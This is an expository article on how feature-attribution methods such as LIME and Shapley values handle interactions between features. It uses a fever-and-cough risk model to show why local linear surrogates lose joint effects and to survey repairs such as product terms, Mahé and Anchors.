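# Feature interactions in explanations of single predictions: local linear surrogates and Shapley values

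## What does it mean for two findings to raise a predicted risk together?

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of measurements, called features, and returns a number. In a medical model, the features might be a patient's age, temperature and blood pressure, and the number might be the risk of dying within a month. Models that predict well are often too large for anyone to understand by reading them. One common kind adds up the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. A doctor who receives a prediction may want to know how the model reached it, and researchers have developed many methods for breaking down a single prediction after the fact. Clinical studies now use these methods widely. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, and 64 of the studies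 reported some form of explainability.

Most of these methods perform feature attribution, assigning one number to each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the user as wanting to know which features mattered and by how much, and the numbers are meant to answer that. Two well-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs near the patient in question, and the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call Shapley values the de facto standard. A model's output may depend on a combination of features, but the explanation gives each feature a separate number. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, regard this as a limitation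 of all the most popular methods.

### The fever-and-cough model

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a decision tree with two yes-or-no features, fever and cough. The tree returns 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. In a user study, the researchers told participants that the output was the risk of a certain disease, so one can read the 80 as points of risk.

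The four combinations of findings (neither, fever only, cough only, both) are equally common. Lundberg and Lee (2017) made the same assumption in an earlier version of the example, published in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, where the data are spread evenly over the four leaves of the tree. The average output is then (0 + 0 + 0 + 80) / 4 = 20. A patient with both findings gets a prediction 60 points above the average, and an attribution method has to divide those 60 points between the fever and the cough.

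There is no obvious way to divide the 80 points between the fever and the cough. Removing either finding lowers the output from 80 to 0, so by this measure each is worth 80 points and together they are worth 160, twice the prediction. If we instead start with a patient who has neither finding, adding either one alone changes nothing, so the two effects sum to 0.

### Additive models and the second difference

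The puzzle would not arise if the model were additive. An additive model consists of a constant plus a separate term for each feature:

f(fever, cough) = c + a(fever) + b(cough)

In such a model, a cough has the same effect whether or not the patient has a fever. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates this with house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000. A big house costs 100,000 more in either location, and a good location adds 50,000 for either size. Now suppose a big house in a good location costs 400,000 and the other three prices stay the same. Adding the two separate effects to the base price gives only 300,000, and no sum of a constant and one term per feature fits all four prices.

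The terms of an additive model need not be linear. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a table in which the output falls from 100 to 90 to 70 as one feature goes from 1 to 2 to 3. The table is still additive because raising the other feature adds 20 in every row. If one cell is changed so that the other feature adds 60 in the last row, the table is no longer additive. Two points always lie on a line, so when each feature has only two values, additive and linear functions coincide, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) point out in *How does this interaction affect me?* An additive model of fever and cough, each either present or absent, is therefore a weighted sum.

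Two features interact in a model when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. More generally, in the survey by Tsang and colleagues, a group of features interacts if one cannot write the model as a sum of parts that each leave out a different member of the group. For example, in *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a mortality model on data from 14,407 people and found that a systolic blood pressure of 180 could add from 0.2 to 0.6 to the predicted log-hazard, depending on the person. Age explained most of this variation, with high blood pressure adding more at younger ages.

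For two yes-or-no features, four model outputs are enough to detect an interaction. The second difference is

f(both) − f(fever only) − f(cough only) + f(neither)

Adding a cough changes the predicted risk by f(both) − f(fever only) if the patient has a fever, and by f(cough only) − f(neither) if not. The second difference is the difference between these two differences, which is where its name comes from. In an additive model it is 0. Conversely, if it is 0, the model is additive on these four cases, because each output equals f(neither) plus, for each finding present, the increase that finding produces alone.

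For the fever-and-cough model, the second difference is 80 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 80. In a model where either finding suffices, the output is 80 for a patient with a fever, a cough or both, so the second difference is 80 − 80 − 80 + 0 = −80. A cough then adds 80 points for a patient without a fever and nothing for a patient with one. The first model follows the AND pattern and the second follows the OR pattern, names that Lundberg and colleagues gave to similar models of fever and cough in the 2019 paper. The table compares them with an additive model in which each finding adds 40 points.

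| Patient | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever only | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Cough only | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Both findings | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Second difference** | **80** | **−80** | **0** |

All three models return 80 for the patient with both findings and 0 for the patient with neither, so we can tell them apart only by their predictions for patients with one finding.

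The second difference excludes the effect each feature has by itself. Lundberg and colleagues pair their AND model with a variant in which a cough adds a further 10 points regardless of fever, so the outputs become 0, 0, 10 and 90. Cough matters more in the variant, but the second difference is still 90 − 0 − 10 + 0 = 80.

The second difference also loses information by compressing four outputs into one number. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) distinguishes cases in which the other features amplify a feature's effect, substitute for it, switch it off or reverse it. The OR pattern is a natural case of substitution, since either finding alone has the same effect as both. A model that returns 40 for a patient with exactly one finding and 0 for everyone else has a second difference of 0 − 40 − 40 + 0 = −80, the same as for OR. But in this model, a cough raises the predicted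 risk for a patient without a fever and lowers it for a patient with one. The sign shows whether the joint effect is more or less than the sum of the separate effects, but telling substitution from reversal requires looking at the four outputs.

Statisticians have long studied interactions with factorial experiments, which try every combination of the factors. Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that no other design could provide information about interactions. For a trial where patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither, *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction on the additive scale by the formula above, with response rates in place of model outputs. Epidemiologists apply the same formula to pairs of risk factors and call the result the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and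 model selection*.

Whether two factors interact also depends on the scale used to measure risk. Suppose the risk is 10 with neither factor, 20 with either one and 40 with both. The second difference is 40 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 10, so there is an interaction on an additive scale. But each factor doubles the risk whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that the presence and extent of an interaction depend on the scale, and that an interaction need not have a meaningful causal interpretation. The choice of scale also matters for a predictive model, whose output might be a probability or the logarithm of one. In the fever-and-cough model, the second difference of 80 means 80 points of risk. For another model, taking logarithms or odds first could change the result.

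### Interaction is not correlation

People who say that fever and cough "go together" may mean that the two are correlated among patients, with many having both. The second difference is calculated only from the model's outputs, so it stays the same however many patients are in each cell of the table.

Whether two findings interact does not depend on whether they are correlated. In the running example, half the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and a quarter have both, as chance would produce, so the findings are uncorrelated. Yet they interact, and the second difference would still be 80 if only one patient in a thousand had both. In a hospital where 45% of patients had both findings, 45% had neither and 5% had each one alone, the findings would be strongly correlated, but the additive model in the table would still have a second difference of 0. The university teaching note *Illustration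 of interaction between two predictors in a regression model* gives a similar example with cars. Engine displacement and horsepower are correlated, but this has no bearing on whether the effect of displacement on mileage differs with horsepower.

Some statistics, however, mix the effects of interaction and correlation. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, consider an outcome Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂, where c sets the strength of the interaction. With no interaction and no correlation, each feature alone explains half the variance of Y and the two together explain all of it. With c = √6 and a correlation of 0.5, the figures are the same. The interaction makes the features explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, the correlation makes them partly redundant, and the two effects cancel. Someone who knew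 only how well each set of features predicts Y could not tell the two cases apart.

### Making a feature absent

To divide the 60 points, an attribution method has to compare the actual prediction with what the model would return if some findings were missing. A model generally needs a value for every feature, so the method must substitute values for the missing findings.

One solution is to use a reference patient, a single fixed input that supplies the values of all absent features. A patient with neither finding is a sensible choice for the running example. Tsang and colleagues, in their work on the four-output comparison, use a similar neutral baseline, meant to convey an absence of signal. The average patient is another common reference, but it is awkward here because averaging a yes-or-no finding such as fever gives a value like 0.5, which no real patient has.

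The alternative is to draw values for the absent features from background data, a sample of patients that often comes from the training set. The method runs the model once for each draw and averages the outputs.

The features that keep their actual values form a coalition, a term from game theory. The value function, written v(S), gives the model's output for each coalition S. If x is the patient and x′ the source of replacement values, then

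- with a reference patient, v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere);
- with background data, v(S) = the average of f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) over the background patients x′.

Two features form four coalitions. The values below are for a patient with both fever and cough, using background data in which the four combinations of these findings are equally common.

| Coalition S | What the method averages | v(S) |
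|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0, 0, 0 and 80 | 20 |
| Fever | 0 without a cough, 80 with one | 40 |
| Cough | 0 without a fever, 80 with one | 40 |
| Fever and cough | 80 | 80 |

In this table, "Fever" means that the patient is known to have a fever, but whether they have a cough is unknown. This differs from a patient with a fever and no cough, for whom the model returns 0. The two meanings coincide when the reference patient has no findings, and v then takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 80.

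The choice therefore affects any second difference computed from v. For the same model and the same patient, the second difference is 80 with the reference patient and 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20 with the background data. Replacing the patient's fever value with that of a background patient who also has a fever changes nothing. Only the quarter of background patients with neither finding contribute to the second difference, and a quarter of 80 is 20.

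Lundberg and colleagues instead define v as the expected output given the known features. This produces the same four numbers in the running example because the findings are independent. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions generally give different results when the findings usually occur together. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list seven ways of representing an absent feature, including these two.

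Someone who decides to use background data must also choose which patients to include. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats that choice as part of the definition, since different background data imply different value functions. Suppose the background patients came from a respiratory ward where everyone coughs and half have a fever. The value would be 40 when neither feature is known, 80 when only fever is known, 40 when only cough is known, and 80 when both are known. Knowing about the cough would then never change the value, although the model still returns 0 for any patient without one.

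## Why does a local linear model lose the joint effect?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They illustrate it with a patient for whom a model predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, with sneezing and headache counting towards flu and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about flu.

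The weights come from a local linear surrogate, the weighted sum that LIME fits near the patient. To fit it, LIME uses only model calls, supplying an input and recording the output, so the same procedure works for a decision tree or a neural network. But no weighted sum can match the fever-and-cough model on all four combinations of findings. The surrogate must be wrong on at least one of them, and its errors depend on settings that a reader of the weights may never see.

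### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first describes the input with on/off features. For a text, each feature is on when a particular word is still there. For an image, each is on when a particular patch is visible and off when it is greyed out. For a table of patient data, a yes-or-no finding is on when it has the patient's own value, and a measurement such as temperature is on when it falls in the same range as the patient's (by default, the ranges are quartiles of the training data). The patient's own record is therefore a row of ones.

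LIME then makes altered copies of the patient's record by switching features off at random. According to the LIME documentation, the version for tabular data makes 5,000 copies by default and draws each yes-or-no finding at random, based on how often it occurs in the training data. LIME runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.

Copies that resemble the patient should count for more in the fit than copies that do not. The kernel is the rule that sets how much each one counts. Ribeiro and colleagues use

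π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where D(z) is the distance between the copy z and the patient, and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as a copy differs in more features. With a small σ it falls quickly.

Finally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum adds up the squared gap between model and surrogate for each altered copy, multiplied by that copy's kernel weight. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, so the explanation lists at most K features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they choose features with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, and then compute the weights of the chosen features by weighted least squares.

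In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing this to the user, though they found that linear explanations worked quite well for the models in their experiments. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) repeats the concern about low fidelity, and some of the variants in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) use a non-linear surrogate instead.

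An interaction is one way for a model to be non-linear near an input. With on/off features it is the only way.

### The weights for a patient with both findings

Suppose a patient has both a fever and a cough, and the model returns 80. In this example, each altered copy has a fever with probability q and, independently, a cough with probability q. The kernel multiplies a copy's weight by w, a number between 0 and 1, for each finding that differs from the patient's. There are four kinds of copy.

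| Altered copy | Probability | Kernel weight | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both findings | q² | 1 | 80 |
| Fever only | q(1 − q) | w | 0 |
| Cough only | q(1 − q) | w | 0 |
| Neither finding | (1 − q)² | w² | 0 |

We assume that the surrogate has an intercept and no penalty, and that the number of copies is large. These assumptions are close to the software's default behaviour. The default fit does include a ridge penalty, which pulls all the weights towards 0, but Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that with 5,000 copies it makes virtually no difference unless the kernel is very narrow. They also proved that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows.

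Multiplying the probabilities by the kernel weights shows what the kernel does. Copies with a fever make up a share

q′ = q / (q + (1 − q)w)

of the total weight, and so do copies with a cough. The findings remain independent. The fit is therefore the same as it would be with no kernel and with each finding present with probability q′ instead of q. A kernel that favours copies close to this patient has the same effect as making fever and cough more common.

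Since the findings are independent in the weighted sample, the weight of fever is the average output with a fever minus the average output without one. Copies with a fever also have a cough in a fraction q′ of cases, so their average output is 80q′. Copies without a fever always get 0. Fever therefore receives a weight of 80q′, and by symmetry so does cough. The surrogate must also match the overall average output, 80q′², which fixes the intercept at 80q′² − 2 × 80q′ × q′ = −80q′². The result is

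g = −80q′² + 80q′ · fever + 80q′ · cough

The weight, 80q′, is the average effect of a fever, which adds 80 points for a copy with a cough and nothing for a copy without one. Similarly, the Banzhaf index in game theory measures a player's power as the average difference the player makes to coalitions of the others. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, showed that weighted least-squares fits lead to weighted versions of this index.

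Subtracting the surrogate from the model leaves

80 · (fever − q′) · (cough − q′)

This remainder is uncorrelated with fever and with cough in the weighted sample, so no change to the surrogate's weights could reduce it. Its second difference is 80, the same as the model's, whatever the value of q′. The surrogate's second difference is 0, so the entire interaction is in the remainder, which LIME discards.

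Suppose each finding is present in half the copies and the kernel is so wide that all copies count equally. Then q = 0.5, w = 1 and q′ = 0.5. Fever and cough get 40 points each, and the intercept is −20.

| Patient | Model | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 0 | −20 | 20 |
| Fever only | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Cough only | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Both findings | 80 | 60 | 20 |

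The surrogate gives the wrong value for all four patients, including the one whose prediction it is supposed to explain. It returns 60 instead of 80 for her, and a negative risk for a patient with neither finding.

### What happens when the kernel narrows

Making the explanation more local does not fix this. As w approaches 0, copies with a changed finding count for less and less, q′ approaches 1, each weight approaches 80, and the intercept approaches −80. In the limit, the surrogate gives the right output for the patient and for the two patients who differ from her by one finding. But the weights of fever and cough add up to 160, twice the prediction, and the surrogate returns −80 for a patient with neither finding.

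If both findings are rare, their weights are smaller. With q = 0.05 and w = 1, fever and cough receive 4 points each, and the surrogate returns 7.8 for a patient with both, while the model predicts 80. A doctor who saw these weights might conclude that neither finding mattered much, although the prediction would be 0 if either one were absent.

These two extremes correspond to the two ways of measuring a finding's effect in the original puzzle, which are removing it from a patient with both findings and adding it to a patient with neither. LIME's weight is always between 0 and 80, and its exact value depends on q′.

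In practice, the weights stay below 80 because the ridge penalty dominates the fit once the altered copies have almost no influence on it. With q = 0.5, 5,000 copies and the default penalty, each weight rises to about 76 as the kernel narrows, then falls back to 40 by the time the width is about a quarter of the default for two features. Garreau and von Luxburg ran the software on a model of wine quality and saw the weights drop to 0 at a width of 0. They explain in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that a very wide kernel requires a simple surrogate to describe the whole model, while a very narrow one leaves nothing to fit except a constant.

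### The default kernel

The default width for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. A copy of the source code, *lime tabular*, shows the exact kernel, which is the square root of exp(−d²/width²). For on/off features, d² is the number of features that have changed. Each change therefore multiplies the weight by

w = exp(−8 / (9 × number of columns))

With two columns, w is about 0.64. If q = 0.5, then q′ is about 0.61, and fever and cough get 49 points each. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives the default width as the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which would make this 47.)

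The weights therefore depend on how many columns the table has, even if the model doesn't use most of them. Suppose the hospital's data have 20 columns, and the decision tree still uses only fever and cough. The kernel becomes wider, w rises to about 0.96, and each finding gets 41 points instead of 49 for the same patient.

The training data matter much more. The software draws findings at their frequencies in the training data, so q might be 0.5 in one hospital and 0.05 in another. With two columns and the default kernel, each finding would get a weight of 49 in the first hospital and 6 in the second, for the same prediction from the same model. When a measurement is divided into quartiles, the chance of drawing the patient's own range is about a quarter. If the tree returned 80 only for patients in the top quartile of both temperature and breathing rate, each measurement would get a weight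 of about 27.

Sarpong and Commey make the general point that different kernels yield different attributions. For yes-or-no findings, one can say exactly when this happens. Let fever add a points for a patient without a cough. With a cough it adds a plus the second difference, so its average effect in the weighted sample is

weight of fever = a + q′ × second difference

If the findings do not interact, q′ drops out and the kernel does not affect the weights. This agrees with the proof in Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the weights for a linear model do not depend on the kernel width. Running LIME at several widths could therefore serve as a rough test for interactions. If the weights change by more than the sampling noise, and the kernel is not so narrow that the penalty matters, the model is not additive near this patient. The change would not show which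 findings interact.

### Different models with the same weights

The formula combines two unknowns, the separate effect and the second difference, into one number, so the reader sees only the total. The table gives the results of the AND, OR and additive models for a patient with both findings when q′ = 0.5.

| Model | Second difference | Weight of fever | Weight of cough | Intercept | Surrogate's output |
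|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 80 | 40 | 40 | −20 | 60 |
| OR | −80 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Additive | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

The weights are identical in all three models, but curing the fever would lower the predicted risk to 0 in the AND model, leave it at 80 in the OR model and halve it in the additive model. With the default kernel for two columns, each finding's weight would be 49 in the AND model, 31 in the OR model and 40 in the additive model. These differences are little help to someone who doesn't already know the model, because an additive model in which each finding added 49 points would produce the same weights as the AND model.

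The intercept differs among the three, but LIME's charts show only the feature weights. The software also returns the surrogate's output for the patient and R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. Both can reveal a problem. For the AND model, R² is 2q′/(1 + q′), which gives the following results.

| q | w | Weight of each finding | Surrogate's output (model: 80) | R² |
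|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 7.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 49 | 68 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 79 | 80 | 0.995 |

A low R² is a reason to distrust the weights, but it does not necessarily indicate an interaction. When features are measurements, the model's output can also vary within a quartile, which no function of the on/off features can capture. *Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, shows for a linear model that the surrogate's error near the input generally stays above 0. A high R² does not rule out an interaction either. In the last row, the fit is almost perfect and the two weights add up to 158, because the copies that would reveal the error hardly count.

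The kernel can even change the sign of a weight. In the earlier model that returns 40 for a patient with exactly one finding and 0 for everyone else, fever adds 40 points without a cough and subtracts 40 with one, so its weight in the explanation for a patient with both is 40 − 80q′. If 30% of the copies have each finding, the weight is 16 with a very wide kernel and about −15 when w = 0.2. At w ≈ 0.43 the weight is 0, so fever appears to have no effect even though adding or removing it always changes the output.

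Sign changes also occur with real data. Garreau and von Luxburg observed one in the wine model. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found another for the word "came", whose weight was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, which defaults to 0.25 for text.

### When more than two findings are necessary

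Suppose the model returns 80 only if the patient has all of p findings, one of which is fever. Fever then changes the output only for copies that have the other p − 1 findings, which account for a share q′ᵖ⁻¹ of the weight. Each finding therefore gets a coefficient of 80 × q′ᵖ⁻¹. With q′ = 0.5, this coefficient halves with every additional finding.

| Findings required | Weight of each | Sum of the weights | Surrogate's output (model: 80) |
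|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

LIME's weights are average effects, so they need not add up to the prediction. With two findings they do add up to 80, which can make it look as if LIME has divided the prediction between the findings, but the larger cases show that this is a coincidence.

Small weights are a particular problem because LIME lists only K features. If five findings are all necessary for the 80 points, each gets a weight of 5. Another finding that always adds 10 points gets a weight of 10 and ranks above all five, even though removing any one of the five would take away all 80 points. If there are a few findings like this 10-point one and K is small, the list could leave out all five.

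*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* contains the same result for measurements. Garreau and von Luxburg considered a model that returns 1 if every measurement lies in a given range, which defines a box, and 0 otherwise. If the patient is in the same quartile as the box for all d measurements, each weight is proportional to q′ᵈ⁻¹, with q equal to one quarter. The weight is smaller if the box covers only part of the quartiles. The result extends to any decision tree or random forest, since their outputs are sums over boxes and LIME's weights for a sum of models are the sums of the weights for each.

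LIME can also give a large weight to a feature whose removal would not change the prediction. Suppose a patient has a fever and no cough, so the AND model returns 0. Removing the fever would still give 0. But when q′ = 0.5, half the copies have a cough, and fever changes the output for those copies. LIME therefore gives this patient's fever a weight of 40 and her lack of a cough a weight of −40. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same kind of artefact when they trained a tree with a single raised region. Points far from the region received a large weight on a feature merely because they lined up with the region along that feature. They consider this undesirable, but expect it to be less visible when there are many features.

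For images, LIME keeps each patch with probability one half. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) studies a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. With a wide kernel, if the shape is spread over p patches, each of them gets a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, as the formula predicts for q′ = 0.5. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this by running LIME on a handwritten digit with 1,000 altered images. If even a tiny part of the shape spills into a second patch, the first patch's weight falls by half.

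### LIME can still find the right features

Garreau and Mardaoui still find the result for images reassuring, because the patches that contain part of the shape share the weight equally and the others, which are irrelevant to the detector, get approximately none. Similarly, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME gives a weight of 0, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that the model does not use. A clearly non-zero weight is therefore evidence that the model uses the feature. But a weight of 0 does not show that the model ignores the feature, as the example at w ≈ 0.43 showed. Even for a linear model, changing the number of ranges from four to five can bring all the weights close to 0 for an input in the middle of the data.

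The results for text are more favourable. LIME randomly chooses how many of the d distinct words in a document to delete, and then which ones, so some altered documents keep almost all their words and others almost none. With a wide kernel and many words, about 1/(p + 1) of the altered documents keep all of a given set of p words, compared with 1/2ᵖ if LIME deleted each word independently with probability 1/2.

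Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the weights for a model that returns 1 if all p words are present and 0 otherwise. Their Proposition 3 gives exact expressions for any kernel width. For many words and a wide kernel, these simplify to about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

for each of the p words, while every other word gets a weight close to 0. A single decisive word gets 1. Two words that matter only together get 0.5 each, three get 0.3 and five get about 0.14. For five image patches, the corresponding weight is only 0.06. Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME gives large weights to the words that the model uses and small weights to the rest, which they call a satisfying property.

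A local linear model is useful to someone who wants to know which features to look at. A doctor who saw equal weights on fever and cough, and none on twenty other findings, would know to look at those two. But she could not learn from the weights that the two findings affect the prediction only in combination, or how much the prediction would change without one of them.

In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the model returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a review with 35 distinct words. The results matched their theory, with high weights for the three words and weights near 0 for the others. For a wide kernel and a long review containing all three words, the approximation gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 each for "about" and "everything". The weight of 0.2 doesn't describe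 the effect of deleting "about" from such a review, whether or not "food" is present. Deleting "about" has no effect while "food" is still there, but it lowers the output from 1 to 0 if only "food" has already been deleted.

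## Can the local model be repaired by allowing interactions?

Anyone who wants to repair a local surrogate first has to notice that it fits badly. The usual evidence is a low R².

### What the fit score reveals

For the AND model, R² is 2q′ / (1 + q′), where q′ is the share of the weight on copies with a given finding. This gives 0.67 at q′ = 0.5 and 0.10 at q′ = 0.05. The formula is 1 minus the ratio of the variance that the surrogate does not explain, 80² · q′²(1 − q′)², to the variance of the outputs, 80² · q′²(1 − q′²).

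If every feature is a yes-or-no finding, and the surrogate includes all of them without a penalty, an R² below 1 proves that some features interact. It doesn't show which ones, and is a poor guide to how strongly they interact. The OR and AND models have second differences of the same size, but at q′ = 0.05 the OR model's R² is 0.97. If a third, independent finding always added 80 points to the AND model's output, R² at q′ = 0.5 would rise from 0.67 to 0.86, although fever and cough would interact exactly as before.

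Low scores are common in practice. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* reports average scores for linear surrogates of a neural network on eight public datasets. The lowest is 0.24 for handwritten digits and the highest is 0.89 for diabetes. California house prices score 0.30. Some of the shortfall may come from curved effects of single measurements rather than from interactions.

In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues suggested using the fit to choose between kinds of surrogate, such as linear models, decision trees and lists of rules, but left this for future work.

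### Adding a product term

The most direct repair is to add the product of fever and cough to the weighted sum:

g = b₀ + b₁ · fever + b₂ · cough + b₃ · fever · cough

The product is 1 for a patient with both findings and 0 for everyone else. The fit is exact because there are four coefficients and four possible outputs. The intercept b₀ is the output for neither finding, b₁ and b₂ are what each finding adds alone, and b₃ is the second difference. The kernel no longer affects the coefficients if all four kinds of copy occur and there is no penalty.

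| Model | b₀ | b₁ (fever) | b₂ (cough) | b₃ (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| OR | 0 | 80 | 80 | −80 |
| Additive | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 40 for exactly one finding | 0 | 40 | 40 | −80 |

LIME gave the first three models identical weights at q′ = 0.5, but their entries in the table differ. The entries for OR and the last model also differ, even though the two models have the same second difference.

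Someone who read only b₁ in the AND model would conclude that fever has no effect, so a reader has to interpret the coefficients together. In their 2021 survey, Tsang and colleagues describe doing this by grouping the terms that contain a given feature. The effect of a fever is then b₁ for a patient without a cough and b₁ + b₃ for a patient with one. These effects are 80 and 0 in the OR model, and 40 and −40 in the last model.

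The difficulty is the number of terms. Thirty findings form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. A surrogate with all the pairs has 466 coefficients, including the intercept. Adding all the triples brings this to 4,526, nearly as many as the 5,000 copies LIME makes by default. For ordinary regression, *LIT-LVM* (2025) warns that the pairs often outnumber the data points and that the regression can then overfit even with a lasso penalty. LIME can always make more copies, but each one requires another call to the model being explained.

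A related problem appears in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), which tests InteractionLIME, a version of LIME for models that score how well a caption matches an image. Its surrogate has a product term for each pair of image patch and caption piece. InteractionLIME did slightly better than the paper's own method at attributing scores to the caption, and the paper suggests this is because there were more samples per caption piece than per image patch.

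A surrogate that includes only pairwise interactions has the same problem with three-way interactions. Suppose the model returns 80 when three findings are all present and 0 otherwise. At q′ = 0.5, the best surrogate with pairs but no triple gives each pair 40 points, each single finding −20 and the intercept 10. It returns 70 for a patient with all three findings, which is closer to 80 than the plain weighted sum's 40. But a reader could take the negative coefficients to mean that each finding alone lowers the risk, when no finding ever lowers it in this model.

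A narrow kernel makes the terms harder to separate. Suppose there are 5,000 copies, each finding is present in half of them, and the kernel multiplies a copy's weight by 0.01 for each changed finding. The roughly 1,250 copies with neither finding are the ones that distinguish a product from two separate effects, but their combined weight is only an eighth of one unaltered copy's. With LIME's default ridge penalty, the fit for the AND model then assigns about 53 points to the product instead of 80, and about 25 to each finding.

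### Finding the interacting groups first

Fitting every product is wasteful if only a few features interact. *Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced Mahé, which looks for the interacting groups before fitting terms for them. Mahé makes altered copies of the input, as LIME does, and trains a small neural network to reproduce the model's outputs on them. If strong weights connect several features to the same unit in the network's first layer, Mahé treats those features as a possible interaction. One trained network yields a ranked list of groups of any size.

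Mahé's explanation is a hierarchy whose first level is LIME's weighted sum. Mahé then freezes those weights and adds a term for a group of features, a small neural network fitted to the part of the output that the weights miss. It adds more groups until the fit stops improving. For the sentence "the film is really not so much bad as bland", R² was 0.62 for the weighted sum, 0.75 after Mahé added the pair "not" and "bad", and 0.92 after it added a group that also contained "bland".

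Tsang and colleagues ran Mahé ten times on each of 40 random inputs per model and tested the fit on held-out copies. They reported results for the cases with detected interactions, which were at least 80% of the inputs. For a sentiment model, the mean squared error fell from 0.101 with the weighted sum to 0.056 with one interaction and 0.024 with all the levels. For an image classifier, the improvement was proportionally smaller, from 0.25 to 0.16.

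They also recruited 60 crowd workers to compare explanations of 40 sentences, with five workers judging each sentence. For 65% of the sentences, a majority of the five preferred the explanation with an interaction (p = 0.029). However, the researchers had picked sentences on which the interaction and LIME's weights disagreed in sign, and they asked which explanation people preferred, so the result doesn't show that the workers understood the model better.

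Mahé does not guarantee that the groups it detects are correct. The researchers recommend using it with fewer than 100 features, so that training the network takes less than 40 seconds.

*SAILS* (2026) fits an additive surrogate to a feature's effects instead of to the model's outputs. In the AND model, the effect of a fever is 80 with a cough and 0 without one, which a weighted sum can represent exactly with a weight of 80 on cough. For measurements, SAILS fits smooth curves to a feature's effect within each interval of its values, so it can show the form of an interaction as well as detect it. In simulations and one real task, it worked for pairs of features but had difficulty with strongly correlated features and with interactions among three or more.

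### If-then rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the weighted sum with a rule. In their example, a sentiment model rates "This movie is not bad" as positive. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in this sentence, which could mislead someone about a sentence containing "not good". The anchor, or rule, for the first sentence is that a text with both "not" and "bad" is positive. The anchor for the other sentence is that a text with both "not" and "good" is negative.

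An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and under which the model nearly always predicts the same class, whatever the other features are. Its precision is how often the model predicts that class for altered copies of the input that meet the conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95. Its coverage is the share of all altered copies that meet the conditions. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It uses more model calls on candidates that are hard to tell apart, and returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that are precise enough.

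Anchors explain class predictions, so suppose the model predicts "high risk" when its output is above 50. If each finding is present in half the copies, "fever" alone has a precision of 0.5 in the AND model, while "fever and cough" has a precision of 1. The anchor therefore correctly includes both findings. In the OR model, either finding alone is enough.

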